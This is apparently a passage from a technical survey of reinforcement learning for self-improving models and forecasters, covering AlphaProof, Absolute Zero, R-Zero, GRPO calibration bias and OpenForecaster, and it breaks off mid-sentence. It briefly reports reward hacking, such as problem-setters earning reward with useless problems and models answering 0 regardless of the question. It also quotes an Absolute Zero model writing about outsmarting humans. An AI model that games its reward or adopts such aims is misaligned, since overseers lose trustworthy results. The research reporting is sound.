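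Lost coverage matters more for a model that is supposed to keep improving than for one that only has to answer questions. The model can start learning to solve a hard problem only from a rare success on it, so a method that makes common solutions more common while eliminating rare ones removes the successes that the next round of training needs. The remedies that have worked so far are partial credit, a few solutions from a stronger model, and training on component skills first. Only partial credit needs neither outside help nor earlier preparation, but it requires a task that a checker can grade in pieces.

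## AlphaZero, AlphaProof and Absolute Zero: systems that make their own training problems

A model that learns from checked answers needs a steady supply of new problems of the right difficulty and a reliable way to tell which answers are right. People wrote most of the problems used in RLVR, and writing ones that challenge a strong model takes experts a long time. Several systems make their own problems instead. Such a system has difficulty meeting both needs because its own answers become less reliable as the problems get harder for it.

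### AlphaZero and the ideal opponent

Board games meet both needs. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and knowing only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same method for all three games but trained a separate network for each (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

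The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the result of the game from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Before each move, AlphaZero runs a tree search that explores many continuations. The search favors moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions, and moves it has seldom tried. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds a better move than the network would pick on its own.

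The network then learns to imitate the search. Suppose the network gives a move a 10% probability, but the search spends 60 of its 100 simulations on that move. Training pushes the network's probability toward 60%, so the next search of a similar position starts from a better guess. Training also pushes the value toward the actual result of the game. If p stands for the network's move probabilities, π for the search's, v for the value and z for the final result, training minimizes

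loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large weights

The squared term is large when the network's predicted result is far from the game's actual result. The sum is large when the network gives low probability to moves the search rated highly.

AlphaZero plays both sides with its latest network, so its opponent improves exactly as fast as it does and nobody has to pick games of the right difficulty. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) generating the games. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

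A simple program can apply the rules of the game exactly, both to generate legal positions and to score the final one, so a lost game is never recorded as a win. The network's value estimates may be badly wrong, but real results correct them. A player can still make a poor move and win because the opponent blunders, but that kind of luck averages out over many games, unlike the errors of a faulty scoring rule.

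### AlphaProof and a million translated problems

Lean is as strict a checker as the rules of chess, but mathematics has no opponent and no single starting position that leads to every problem. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) adapts AlphaZero's method to this setting. The resulting system, AlphaProof, treats a proof as a single-player game. Each move is a tactic, a Lean command that advances the proof by a step, and the system loses one point per tactic, which encourages short proofs. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search explores combinations of tactics.

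AlphaProof's network started by training on a large body of code and mathematical text, then trained on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

AlphaProof also needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. The team trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about 1 million ordinary-language problems into Lean, usually in many different versions, which produced about 80 million statements. Many translations were wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the model's first translation was correct only 60% of the time. AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated problem, because it was a precise statement that was either provable or not. The system randomly assigned each attempt to proving or disproving the statement, and Lean checked the result.

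A scheduler kept the problems at a suitable difficulty for AlphaProof, as AlphaZero's opponent did in self-play. It gave priority to statements that AlphaProof had rarely tried or solved only some of the time, and lower priority to those it always or never solved. By the end of this training, which took about 80,000 TPU-days, AlphaProof had proved or disproved most of the 80 million statements. This shows how much it had learned, but also that even a set this large can run out of unsolved problems.

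For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains on variations of each problem while it keeps trying to prove the original. Gemini writes simpler versions, generalizations and possible intermediate results, then uses the promising ones to produce more, until there are hundreds of thousands. The table shows how this affected AlphaProof's results on past non-geometry IMO problems.

| Computing per problem | Problems solved |
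|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% |

Training on variants clearly helped, but at a steep price. The last tenfold increase in computing added only 4.4 percentage points.

The team also submitted AlphaProof's solutions to the 2024 IMO problems for scoring. AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's three proofs took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, far longer than contestants get. People translated the problems into Lean. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini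 generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of them.

AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arrangement. On past IMO problems, its best success rate was 20.3% in combinatorics and 75.7% in number theory. Only 33.3% of the translator's versions of combinatorics problems were correct, so AlphaProof may have had too few correctly translated ones to practice on. The subject could also be harder for it for other reasons.

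### The Riemann hypothesis

AlphaProof worked on competition problems, which draw on a fixed stock of known ideas. AI has since gone far beyond such problems. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, an Anthropic AI model, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean.

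The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, so the communities also checked that statement. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. For two of those checkers, there is also a formal proof that they never accept an incorrect proof, assuming that set theory itself is sound.

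*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker verified the full proof in less than 28 minutes. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof for 167 years, so this is an extreme case of a proof being easier to check than to find.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of AI models. It still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove in ordinary mathematical language. A checker can therefore give a model reliable feedback on work that people do not yet understand.

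The proof shows what AI can do in a domain where a computer can check the result, but it isn't by itself an example of a self-improvement loop. In a loop, the proof would go back into training, and the improved model would then make or choose its next problem. This problem came from Bernhard Riemann, and the published checks establish that the proof is correct but not how Claude learned to find it.

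### Absolute Zero: one model as author and solver

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, May 2025) came closer to a full loop. It trained a single language model both to write programming puzzles and to solve them, with a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs, as the checker. Each puzzle has a program (for example, one that adds the squares of two numbers), an input and an output, and the model must work out whichever part is missing.

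| Task type | What the model sees | What it must find | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | Inputs 2 and 3 give 13 |
| Abduction | Program and output | Any input that gives this output | 13 could come from 2 and 3 |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also works on hidden examples | 1 and 2 give 5, and 2 and 3 give 13, so add the squares |

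For deduction and abduction puzzles, the model writes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model can therefore create puzzles it cannot solve and still have correct answers to them. The interpreter also screens out programs that crash, use restricted software packages, or give different outputs when run twice.

The model earns a reward for setting useful puzzles as well as for solving them. It attempts each new puzzle several times, and if a share s of the attempts succeeds, the puzzle earns

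reward = 1 − s, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzles that the model can still occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty. A puzzle solved in 1 of 8 attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while one solved in 4 of 8 gets 0.5.

Training started from one trivial program, which returned its input unchanged, and the researchers say even this was optional. Later prompts included samples of the model's earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different. The "zero" in the name means that this stage used no human-made problems, though the base models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, had already been trained on human-written text and code.

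The 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. Its overall score, the average of the two, rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, scored 48.6%. The overall gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On puzzles like those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the two larger ones kept improving.

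These gains are useful but not extraordinary. The general 7-billion-parameter model reached 46.8% through Absolute Zero, almost the same as the 46.7% scored by Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. The models answered each question only once, and some of the tests are small, so the coding model's 13-point gain on AIME 2024 represents four more problems. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points overall with Absolute Zero, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-made mathematics problems.

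Most of the improvement came from practicing on puzzles with correct answers, and surprisingly little came from learning to set better ones. When the researchers trained the general model only to solve puzzles, while still asking it to write them, its overall score rose from 39.8% to 45.4%, which is 80% of the gain from the full method.

Training the problem-setter may matter more when it would otherwise not change. In *Search Self-play* (2025), models learn to answer questions by searching for information. The questions stayed difficult when the setter and solver trained together, but when the setter was fixed, the solver quickly mastered its questions and its average reward leveled off near 0.9. In Absolute Zero, the setter and solver were the same model, so the setter changed as the solver trained, even when it wasn't trained to set problems.

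The interpreter checks only the answers, not the reasoning behind them. In one attempt, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues saw several worrying passages like this from the model and take them as a reason for continued human oversight of such systems.

### Trusting the most common answer

Most questions can't be checked by a code interpreter or proof checker. One substitute is a majority vote, in which the model answers a question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. Whether a model can learn from its own judgments depends on the generation-verification gap. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines this as the improvement in the average quality of a model's outputs when a verifier's scores determine how much weight each output gets. A model can act as its own verifier, but it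 can learn from its judgments only if they pick out its better answers.

A vote makes the gap positive on some questions and negative on others. Suppose the model chooses between one right answer and one tempting wrong one. If it is right 60% of the time, the majority of three answers is right 64.8% of the time, but if it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 35.2% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes pushes the model toward always giving its most likely answer, even when that answer is wrong. Accuracy can still rise if the most common answer is usually right. But once the model always gives that answer, it can improve further only if training on some questions changes its answers to others.

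In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions and earned a reward for each one that agreed with the most common answer. At its best, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new competition problems. On two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training on the true answers.

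On the third and largest set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept producing gradual gains. The reward measured only whether the model's answers agreed, and it jumped just as accuracy fell because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received full marks because all its other attempts also ended in 0. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0.

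Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping before the collapse by tracking accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers. This works, but it brings back the outside check that the method was meant to avoid. Their early gains should also be treated with some caution, because random rewards improved some Qwen models at mathematics too. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026), it is still unsettled when training without known answers works. The paper examines whether the errors in majority votes share a common direction across a batch of questions, since errors that don't may partly cancel out.

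### R-Zero: self-made problems without an outside check

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, combined self-made problems with majority votes. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained each in turn. The Solver answers each question 10 times. If a share p of its answers matches the most common one, the Challenger earns

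reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when exactly half the answers agree and zero when they all do. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those for which between 3 and 7 of its 10 answers agreed, with the most common answer serving as the key.

The table shows the average score on seven mathematics tests, in percent, after each round of training.

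| Base model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and larger models took longer to decline. All three still ended well above where they started.

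The answer keys got worse as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated its answers as correct. By that standard, the majority vote was right 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a decline is to be expected because the Challenger gets the highest reward for questions that split the Solver's answers, where a vote is least reliable. In Absolute Zero, a harder puzzle still gets a correct key, because the interpreter computes it.

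The early gains did not require an outside check. In tests by Huang and colleagues, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero on average mathematics scores for all four base models they compared. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, R-Zero scored 49.9% and Absolute Zero 46.4%. (The 49.9% comes from the paper's main results, which differ slightly from its round-by-round figures.) But R-Zero had an advantage because it practiced on mathematics, while Absolute Zero practiced on code. The comparison also covers only a short period of training, which gives bad answer keys little time to do damage.

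### Problems that stop being useful

Even a perfect checker does not measure whether a problem is worth solving. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) groups Absolute Zero and R-Zero with methods that improve quickly but become unstable after a few rounds, as the problem-setter drifts toward trivial or impossible tasks. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes another failure, in which the problems look different but exercise the same skill. For example, a question about two trains and one about mixing paint might both require solving the same pair of equations. R-Zero penalizes similar wording within a batch, so the penalty would miss this kind of repetition, as well as questions that return in later rounds.

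Some newer systems bring in information from outside the model. The problem-setter in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) draws on material from pre-training, and *SPADE* (2026) reports that this kept performance rising beyond the point where R-Zero leveled off. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search engine. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the model writes optimization problems along with code that passes them to specialized solving software. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the problem-setter and solver to try to cover tasks that have no objective check. This could extend the method to many more subjects, but the solver may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

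The best evidence that a system can keep making useful problems comes from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which used Lean and ran much longer than earlier experiments. In long runs, the problem-setter learned to earn rewards with artificially complicated problems that taught the solver nothing, even though Lean checked every proof. The researchers therefore had the model also act as a guide, scoring each new problem on how natural it is and how closely it relates to unsolved target problems.

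With the guide, the system took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the projected plateau of the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method. After 200 rounds, its 7-billion-parameter model had solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model solved with four attempts per problem. This comparison favors the small model, because the study counts problems solved at any point in training, which gives it many more attempts. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is fairer and suggests that self-made problems can take a model further than a fixed set. But the system depended on the target problems to keep its own problems relevant, and on Lean to check the proofs.

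## A 14-billion-parameter forecaster trained on prediction-market outcomes

Forecasts are harder to learn from than proofs, because their scores arrive late and depend partly on luck. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning still works despite these problems. They trained a fairly small language model on the outcomes of past events. It became a better forecaster than OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, but was still much less accurate than prediction-market prices. They also had to change GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, because the standard version pushes probabilities toward 0% and 100%.

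### Training on past events

About 10,000 of the training questions came from Polymarket, a market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. A contract trading at 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. A system built by Lightning Rod Labs, where three of the five authors work, generated about 100,000 more questions. All were yes-or-no questions on subjects from the economy and politics to weather and culture.

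For each market question, the researchers picked a random time between the market's opening and its scheduled close as the forecast date. The model received news headlines from before that day, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. The event had already been settled, so the forecast could be scored immediately. The reward was the negative Brier score, so better forecasts received higher rewards. An answer with no readable probability received −1, the worst possible reward.

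The model saw each question only once, in order of date. On a second pass, it could recall outcomes learned in the first instead of forecasting them, which Turtel and colleagues warn causes severe overfitting. This risk may depend on the setup. A later training recipe, Thinking Machines Lab's *Forecasting with RL*, makes two passes over 1,024 market questions, and scores on later events did not fall, although most of the improvement came in the first pass.

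The starting model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from Alibaba. DeepSeek had already trained it on solutions written by R1, so it could produce long chains of reasoning before it saw any forecasting questions. The ReMax algorithm produced the best results. The researchers' version subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward from each attempt's actual reward and, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation.

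### Accuracy and calibration

The test used 1,265 Polymarket questions, and every training question had been settled before the earliest test question. The trained model's entry is the average of seven forecasts per question. Lower is better in both columns.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained ensemble | 0.190 | 0.062 |
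| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 39% of the gap between the original model and the market. The ensemble's lead over o1 was 0.011 before rounding, which is statistically significant at the 5% level. A little of that lead may come from averaging, since the Brier score of an averaged forecast is never worse than the average score of its members. In an earlier version of the study, averaging lowered the score from 0.195 to 0.193.

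The improvement seems to come mainly from better discrimination rather than greater caution. If the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency were of similar size across the scale, lowering ECE from 0.089 to 0.062 would reduce squared calibration error from about 0.008 to 0.004. Better calibration would then explain only 0.004 of the 0.025 improvement in Brier score. If the gaps were very uneven, calibration would explain a larger share.

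The earlier version used a different test set of about 3,300 questions, and its two main comparisons differed. On that set, the ensemble was as well calibrated as the market, with an ECE of about 0.042 for each, but its Brier score of 0.193 was not significantly better than o1's 0.197. The market's Brier score was 0.162 on that set and 0.151 on the newer one. Scores from different sets are not directly comparable, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns, but on both sets the ensemble's Brier score was about 0.02 better than the original model's and more than 0.03 worse than the market's.

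The generated questions added little. In the earlier version, a single model trained with ReMax on the 10,000 market questions scored 0.197, and one trained on all 110,000 questions scored 0.195, a difference that could easily be chance. Either the model learned less from generated questions than from real ones, or it needed relatively few questions to learn most of what it could from outcomes.

### Simulated bets against the market

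Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets at Polymarket's prices. The model bought one share that paid $1 if the event happened when its probability was above the market price, or one that paid $1 if the event did not happen when its probability was below. Each share cost one cent more than the last quoted price, to stand in for fees and any gap between the quoted price and what a buyer would pay.

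The ensemble made a profit of $52 on shares costing $433, a return of 12% (the researchers describe it as approximately 10%). A model trained with GRPO without the division made $54 on $428. If the bets were independent, chance would typically move the total by up to about $18, so the profits are probably not luck, but the $2 difference between the models is too small to show that either is better.

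The forecaster had a worse Brier score than the market but still made a profit, because a bettor only needs to know which way the price is wrong on enough questions. Almost all of the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. On those, the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied, for a return of about 20%. Where the market was confident, the model did no better than chance.

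The simulated profit is weaker evidence that training helped than it appears, because every model made money, including the original, even when betting on every question was required. Some of the profit may therefore come from unreliable prices. The last quoted price in a thinly traded market can be out of date, and a real buyer might not find anyone willing to sell at it. The model also bought only one share at a time, and larger purchases would push the price up. Turtel and colleagues do not present the result as an estimate of what the model could earn in financial markets.

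### When good forecasts score badly

On a single question, luck can give the better score to the worse forecast. On events with an 80% chance, a forecaster who always says 80% beats one who always says 70% by an average of 0.01 in Brier score. On any single event, though, the better forecaster scores either 0.05 better or 0.15 worse, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.08. It takes about 256 unrelated events for the average lead to reach twice its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in that average. Separating 80% from 78% in the same way takes about 6,400 events. Smaller errors take more questions to detect, so noise matters more as a forecaster improves.

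The same arithmetic applies to the comparison with o1. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. The lead was 0.011, so

standard error ≤ 0.011 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 0.0056

That is for 1,265 questions. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so for a test with only 265 similar questions the limit would be

0.0056 × √(1,265 ÷ 265) ≈ 0.012

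The standard error roughly doubles and could exceed the lead. Many real improvements in forecasting are about this size, and a test with a few hundred questions will often miss them or make them look like declines. The limit also implies that the difference between the two forecasters on a single question could vary by as much as 0.2, about 18 times the average lead.

Thinking Machines Lab's recipe, for example, checks progress on 256 questions from later events. With the model GLM-5.3, the Brier score improved from 0.205 before training to 0.194 after 48 steps and 0.159 after 64. The measured improvement was therefore 0.011 at step 48 and 0.046 just 16 steps later. The questions were the same at each check, so the differences came from changes in the model and randomness in its answers, but in such a small set a few changed forecasts can move the average a long way. Some questions also concern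 the same event, such as the possible results of one football match, so the set provides less evidence than 256 unrelated questions would.

Training on market prices instead of outcomes can reduce noise. A price of 80% gives more information about how likely a single event was than the fact that it happened. But a model trained to match prices also learns the market's mistakes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) found in simulations that prices gave better estimates of the true probability when there was little data. With more data, the noise in outcomes averaged out while the bias in prices remained, so a forecaster meant to beat the market eventually has to learn from outcomes.

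### How GRPO makes forecasts too extreme

Noise in outcomes slows learning but does not by itself bias forecasts. Standard GRPO introduces a bias because it divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Suppose again that an event has an 80% chance, and the model makes two attempts, forecasting 78% and 82%. Both are equally far from the true probability, so training should favor neither. The table shows the advantage of the 82% forecast.

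| Outcome | Chance | Advantage before division | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 80% | +0.008 | +1 |
| The event does not happen | 20% | −0.032 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | +0.6 |

Before the division, the higher forecast gains a little four times out of five and loses four times as much the rest of the time, so its gains and losses balance exactly on average. This balance is why the Brier score rewards honest forecasts. The division makes the gains and losses the same size, so only how often each forecast wins matters. The higher forecast wins more often, so training pushes the model above 80%.

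Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, identified this effect for yes-or-no events. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers. Their Proposition 2 shows that, with large groups, standard GRPO trains the model as if the event had a different probability. For a yes-or-no event with true probability p, that false target is

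target = (p ÷ σ₁) ÷ [p ÷ σ₁ + (1 − p) ÷ σ₀]

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the rewards if the event happens, and σ₀ is the standard deviation if it does not. (The formula leaves out the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) When forecasts cluster near 80%, a small change in the forecast changes the Brier score by 0.4 times as much if the event happens and by 1.6 times as much if it doesn't. The two weights are therefore 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 and 0.2 ÷ 1.6 = 0.125, and the target is 2 ÷ 2.125, or 94%.

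The target then moves as the model approaches it. For closely clustered forecasts, the formula simplifies to

target odds = true odds × current odds

An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. If the model forecasts 80% for such an event, its target is four times those odds, 16 to 1, or 94%. At 94%, the target is 64 to 1, or 98.5%, and at 98.5% it is 256 to 1, or 99.6%. Training moves the forecast toward each target in small steps, but the target is always more extreme than the forecast. The forecast for an event with a 20% chance drifts toward 0% in the same way. Switching to the logarithmic score does not help, because it produces the same targets.

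The division is much less harmful in mathematics, where a problem's correct answer is the same on every attempt. There, the division changes how much weight each problem gets but not which answers earn the higher reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) likewise found that the division had little effect when rewards were noise-free and did harm when they were noisy and close together.

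Bereket and Leskovec first tested the problem on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen probability of a "yes". A very simple model had to learn the probability for each category, choosing from 1% to 99%. With standard GRPO, it ended up at 99% for every category above 50% and at 1% for every category below, so a 60% category and a 90% category got the same forecast. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when the researchers removed the division. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because both versions were right 75% of the time when the researchers counted any forecast above 50% as a "yes".

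They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the results of real experiments in which biologists reduced the activity of a gene in human cells. The model estimated the chance that this would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Standard GRPO gave an ECE of 0.292, and GRPO without the division gave 0.036. Accuracy was again almost identical, at 67% and 68%. Two other algorithms that don't use the division, including proximal policy optimization, were also well calibrated. The comparison is somewhat unfair to standard GRPO because the researchers evaluated it late in training, after its performance on separate validation questions had started to fall. They did this to see the method's eventual results, and stopping earlier would probably have limited the miscalibration.

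Ye and colleagues tested the division on a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searched for news before forecasting real events. They trained it with and without the division, first using the Brier score as the reward and then the logarithmic score. Their questions could have many answers, so they used a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors for all the answers and runs from 0 to 2.

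| Training reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without division | Unusable forecasts with division | Unusable forecasts without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

Each version made 3,188 forecasts. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on the same questions, so training with the division made it worse. In the Brier-reward runs, about half the gap comes from unusable forecasts, which received the worst possible score of 2. The gap was just as large in the logarithmic-reward runs, but both versions made similar numbers of unusable forecasts, so almost all of it comes from the probabilities themselves. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either pair. The division mostly harmed the model's calibration rather than its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

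This is stronger evidence than Turtel and colleagues provide for the same change. When they trained on 10,000 questions, removing the division improved GRPO's Brier score only from 0.210 to 0.206. ReMax reached 0.197, but it also used a learned baseline and twice the learning rate, so the division can't explain the whole difference between ReMax and GRPO.

With more than two possible answers, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between answers. Ye and colleagues observed overconfidence, but their proposition does not guarantee it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also leaves out the division to keep the training signal tied to the scoring rule.

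Removing the division can hurt training when a model has to satisfy several rewards at once. *GDPO* (2026) describes small models trained both to choose the right software tool and to write the request in the right format. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, standard GRPO raised correct formatting from 5% to 76%, but without the division it fell to 0%. This matters for forecasting because a model has to produce readable answers as well as good probabilities. The failure is not inevitable, since Ye and colleagues combined a forecasting reward with a format reward and did not see it.

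### Gibberish, mixed languages and false certainty

Turtel and colleagues ran into both problems. With standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, the model reasoned that the chance was "extremely low, almost zero" and answered 0. In another case it expressed doubt but still claimed complete certainty, writing that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1".

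The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for moving from near-certainty to certainty. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecast of 0% has an expected score only 0.0001 worse than the correct forecast. The logarithmic score instead gives an infinite penalty when an event happens after a forecast of 0%. In practice, developers have to cap that penalty, as Ye and colleagues did.

Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts fell in the two extreme tenths, but the model's writing deteriorated. It switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence when writing about the American football player Patrick Mahomes, and elsewhere it dropped parts of words and left sentences unfinished. The reward depended on the final probability, so training could reinforce incoherent text that happened to end in a probability that scored well.

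The researchers responded with guardrails that deducted reward for stray passages in other languages, nonsense strings and answers with no explanation. They also limited answer length and set a rule for stopping training early. With the guardrails, the model trained on the larger set of questions put 13.1% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, and many forecasts that would have been 0 were now slightly above it. Gibberish became less common but did not disappear. Because the amount of data changed at the same time as the guardrails, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

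The guardrails check that the model gives an explanation, but not that the explanation supports the forecast. Bereket and Leskovec similarly note that their gene model learned to give well-calibrated probabilities, but that its written reasoning did not necessarily show careful thinking about uncertainty. A model can learn how often it is right on a type of question without learning to weigh the evidence on a particular one.

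## OpenForecaster and Future-as-Label: training on past news instead of waiting

A language model's training data doesn't cover events after its knowledge cutoff, so it can practice forecasting events that have already happened instead of waiting for new outcomes. The 14-billion-parameter forecaster in the previous section was trained this way, but mostly on prediction-market questions, which people have to write. Two later projects, OpenForecaster (December 2025) and Future-as-Label (January 2026), used software to write nearly all their training questions from news articles. Both greatly improved their models' forecasting scores, though much of the gain seems to come from more realistic confidence. The method works only if the answers stay hidden from the model, which is hard to ensure.

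### From 248,321 articles to 52,183 questions

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained OpenForecaster on open-ended questions, which ask for a name or a place instead of a yes or no. A model can answer yes-or-no questions correctly half the time by guessing, so training on them often reinforces bad reasoning. Prediction markets also cover a narrow range of subjects. According to the team's summary, *OpenForecaster*, sports make up 81% of the questions in ProphetArena, a benchmark that draws on the market Kalshi.

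The training articles appeared in Forbes, CNN, Deutsche Welle, the Hindustan Times and the Irish Times between June 2023 and April 2025. The language model DeepSeek-V3 generated up to three questions from each article, each with background, rules for settling it, and a short answer taken from the article. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, did most of the checking.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
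| DeepSeek-V3 writes questions from 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
| Llama-4-Maverick removes those that the article does not clearly settle | 295,274 |
| It keeps the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| It rewrites questions that reveal their answers, and a text search removes the rest | 150,500 |
| The researchers remove questions with numerical answers | 62,279 |
| They keep questions settled after January 1, 2024 | 52,183 |

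One question, from the separate set of 207 that the team used to compare designs, asks who will become Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025. It is based on the Guardian's live blog from that day. The background mentions only that parliament is due to vote, and under the rules, the answer is to be taken from parliament's official announcement. The answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.

DeepSeek-V3 was told not to give answers away, yet over 40% of the questions that reached the rewriting step contained the answer word for word. To measure the effect, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on three versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it a worse forecaster, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions without the leaks improved it, and training on only 10,000 questions that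 had passed every filter improved it more. The conference version of the paper, *Curating the Future*, presents the need for filtering as one of its main findings.

Even a question that passes every filter can reveal part of the outcome. The Ukraine question reveals that the country will have a new prime minister by July 17, which a forecaster in June could not have been sure of. The model therefore practices predicting who will get the job, but not whether there will be a new prime minister at all. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, which shares two authors with OpenForecaster, attributes this bias to the news itself, because journalists rarely report what didn't happen. It found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in an earlier news-based set. Many of those questions were also too specific for anyone to have asked in advance,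 such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

### Why the model answered "Unknown"

OpenForecaster gives one answer to each question and a probability q that the answer is right. Another language model decides whether the answer matches the correct one, so that "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" count as the same. The score is then

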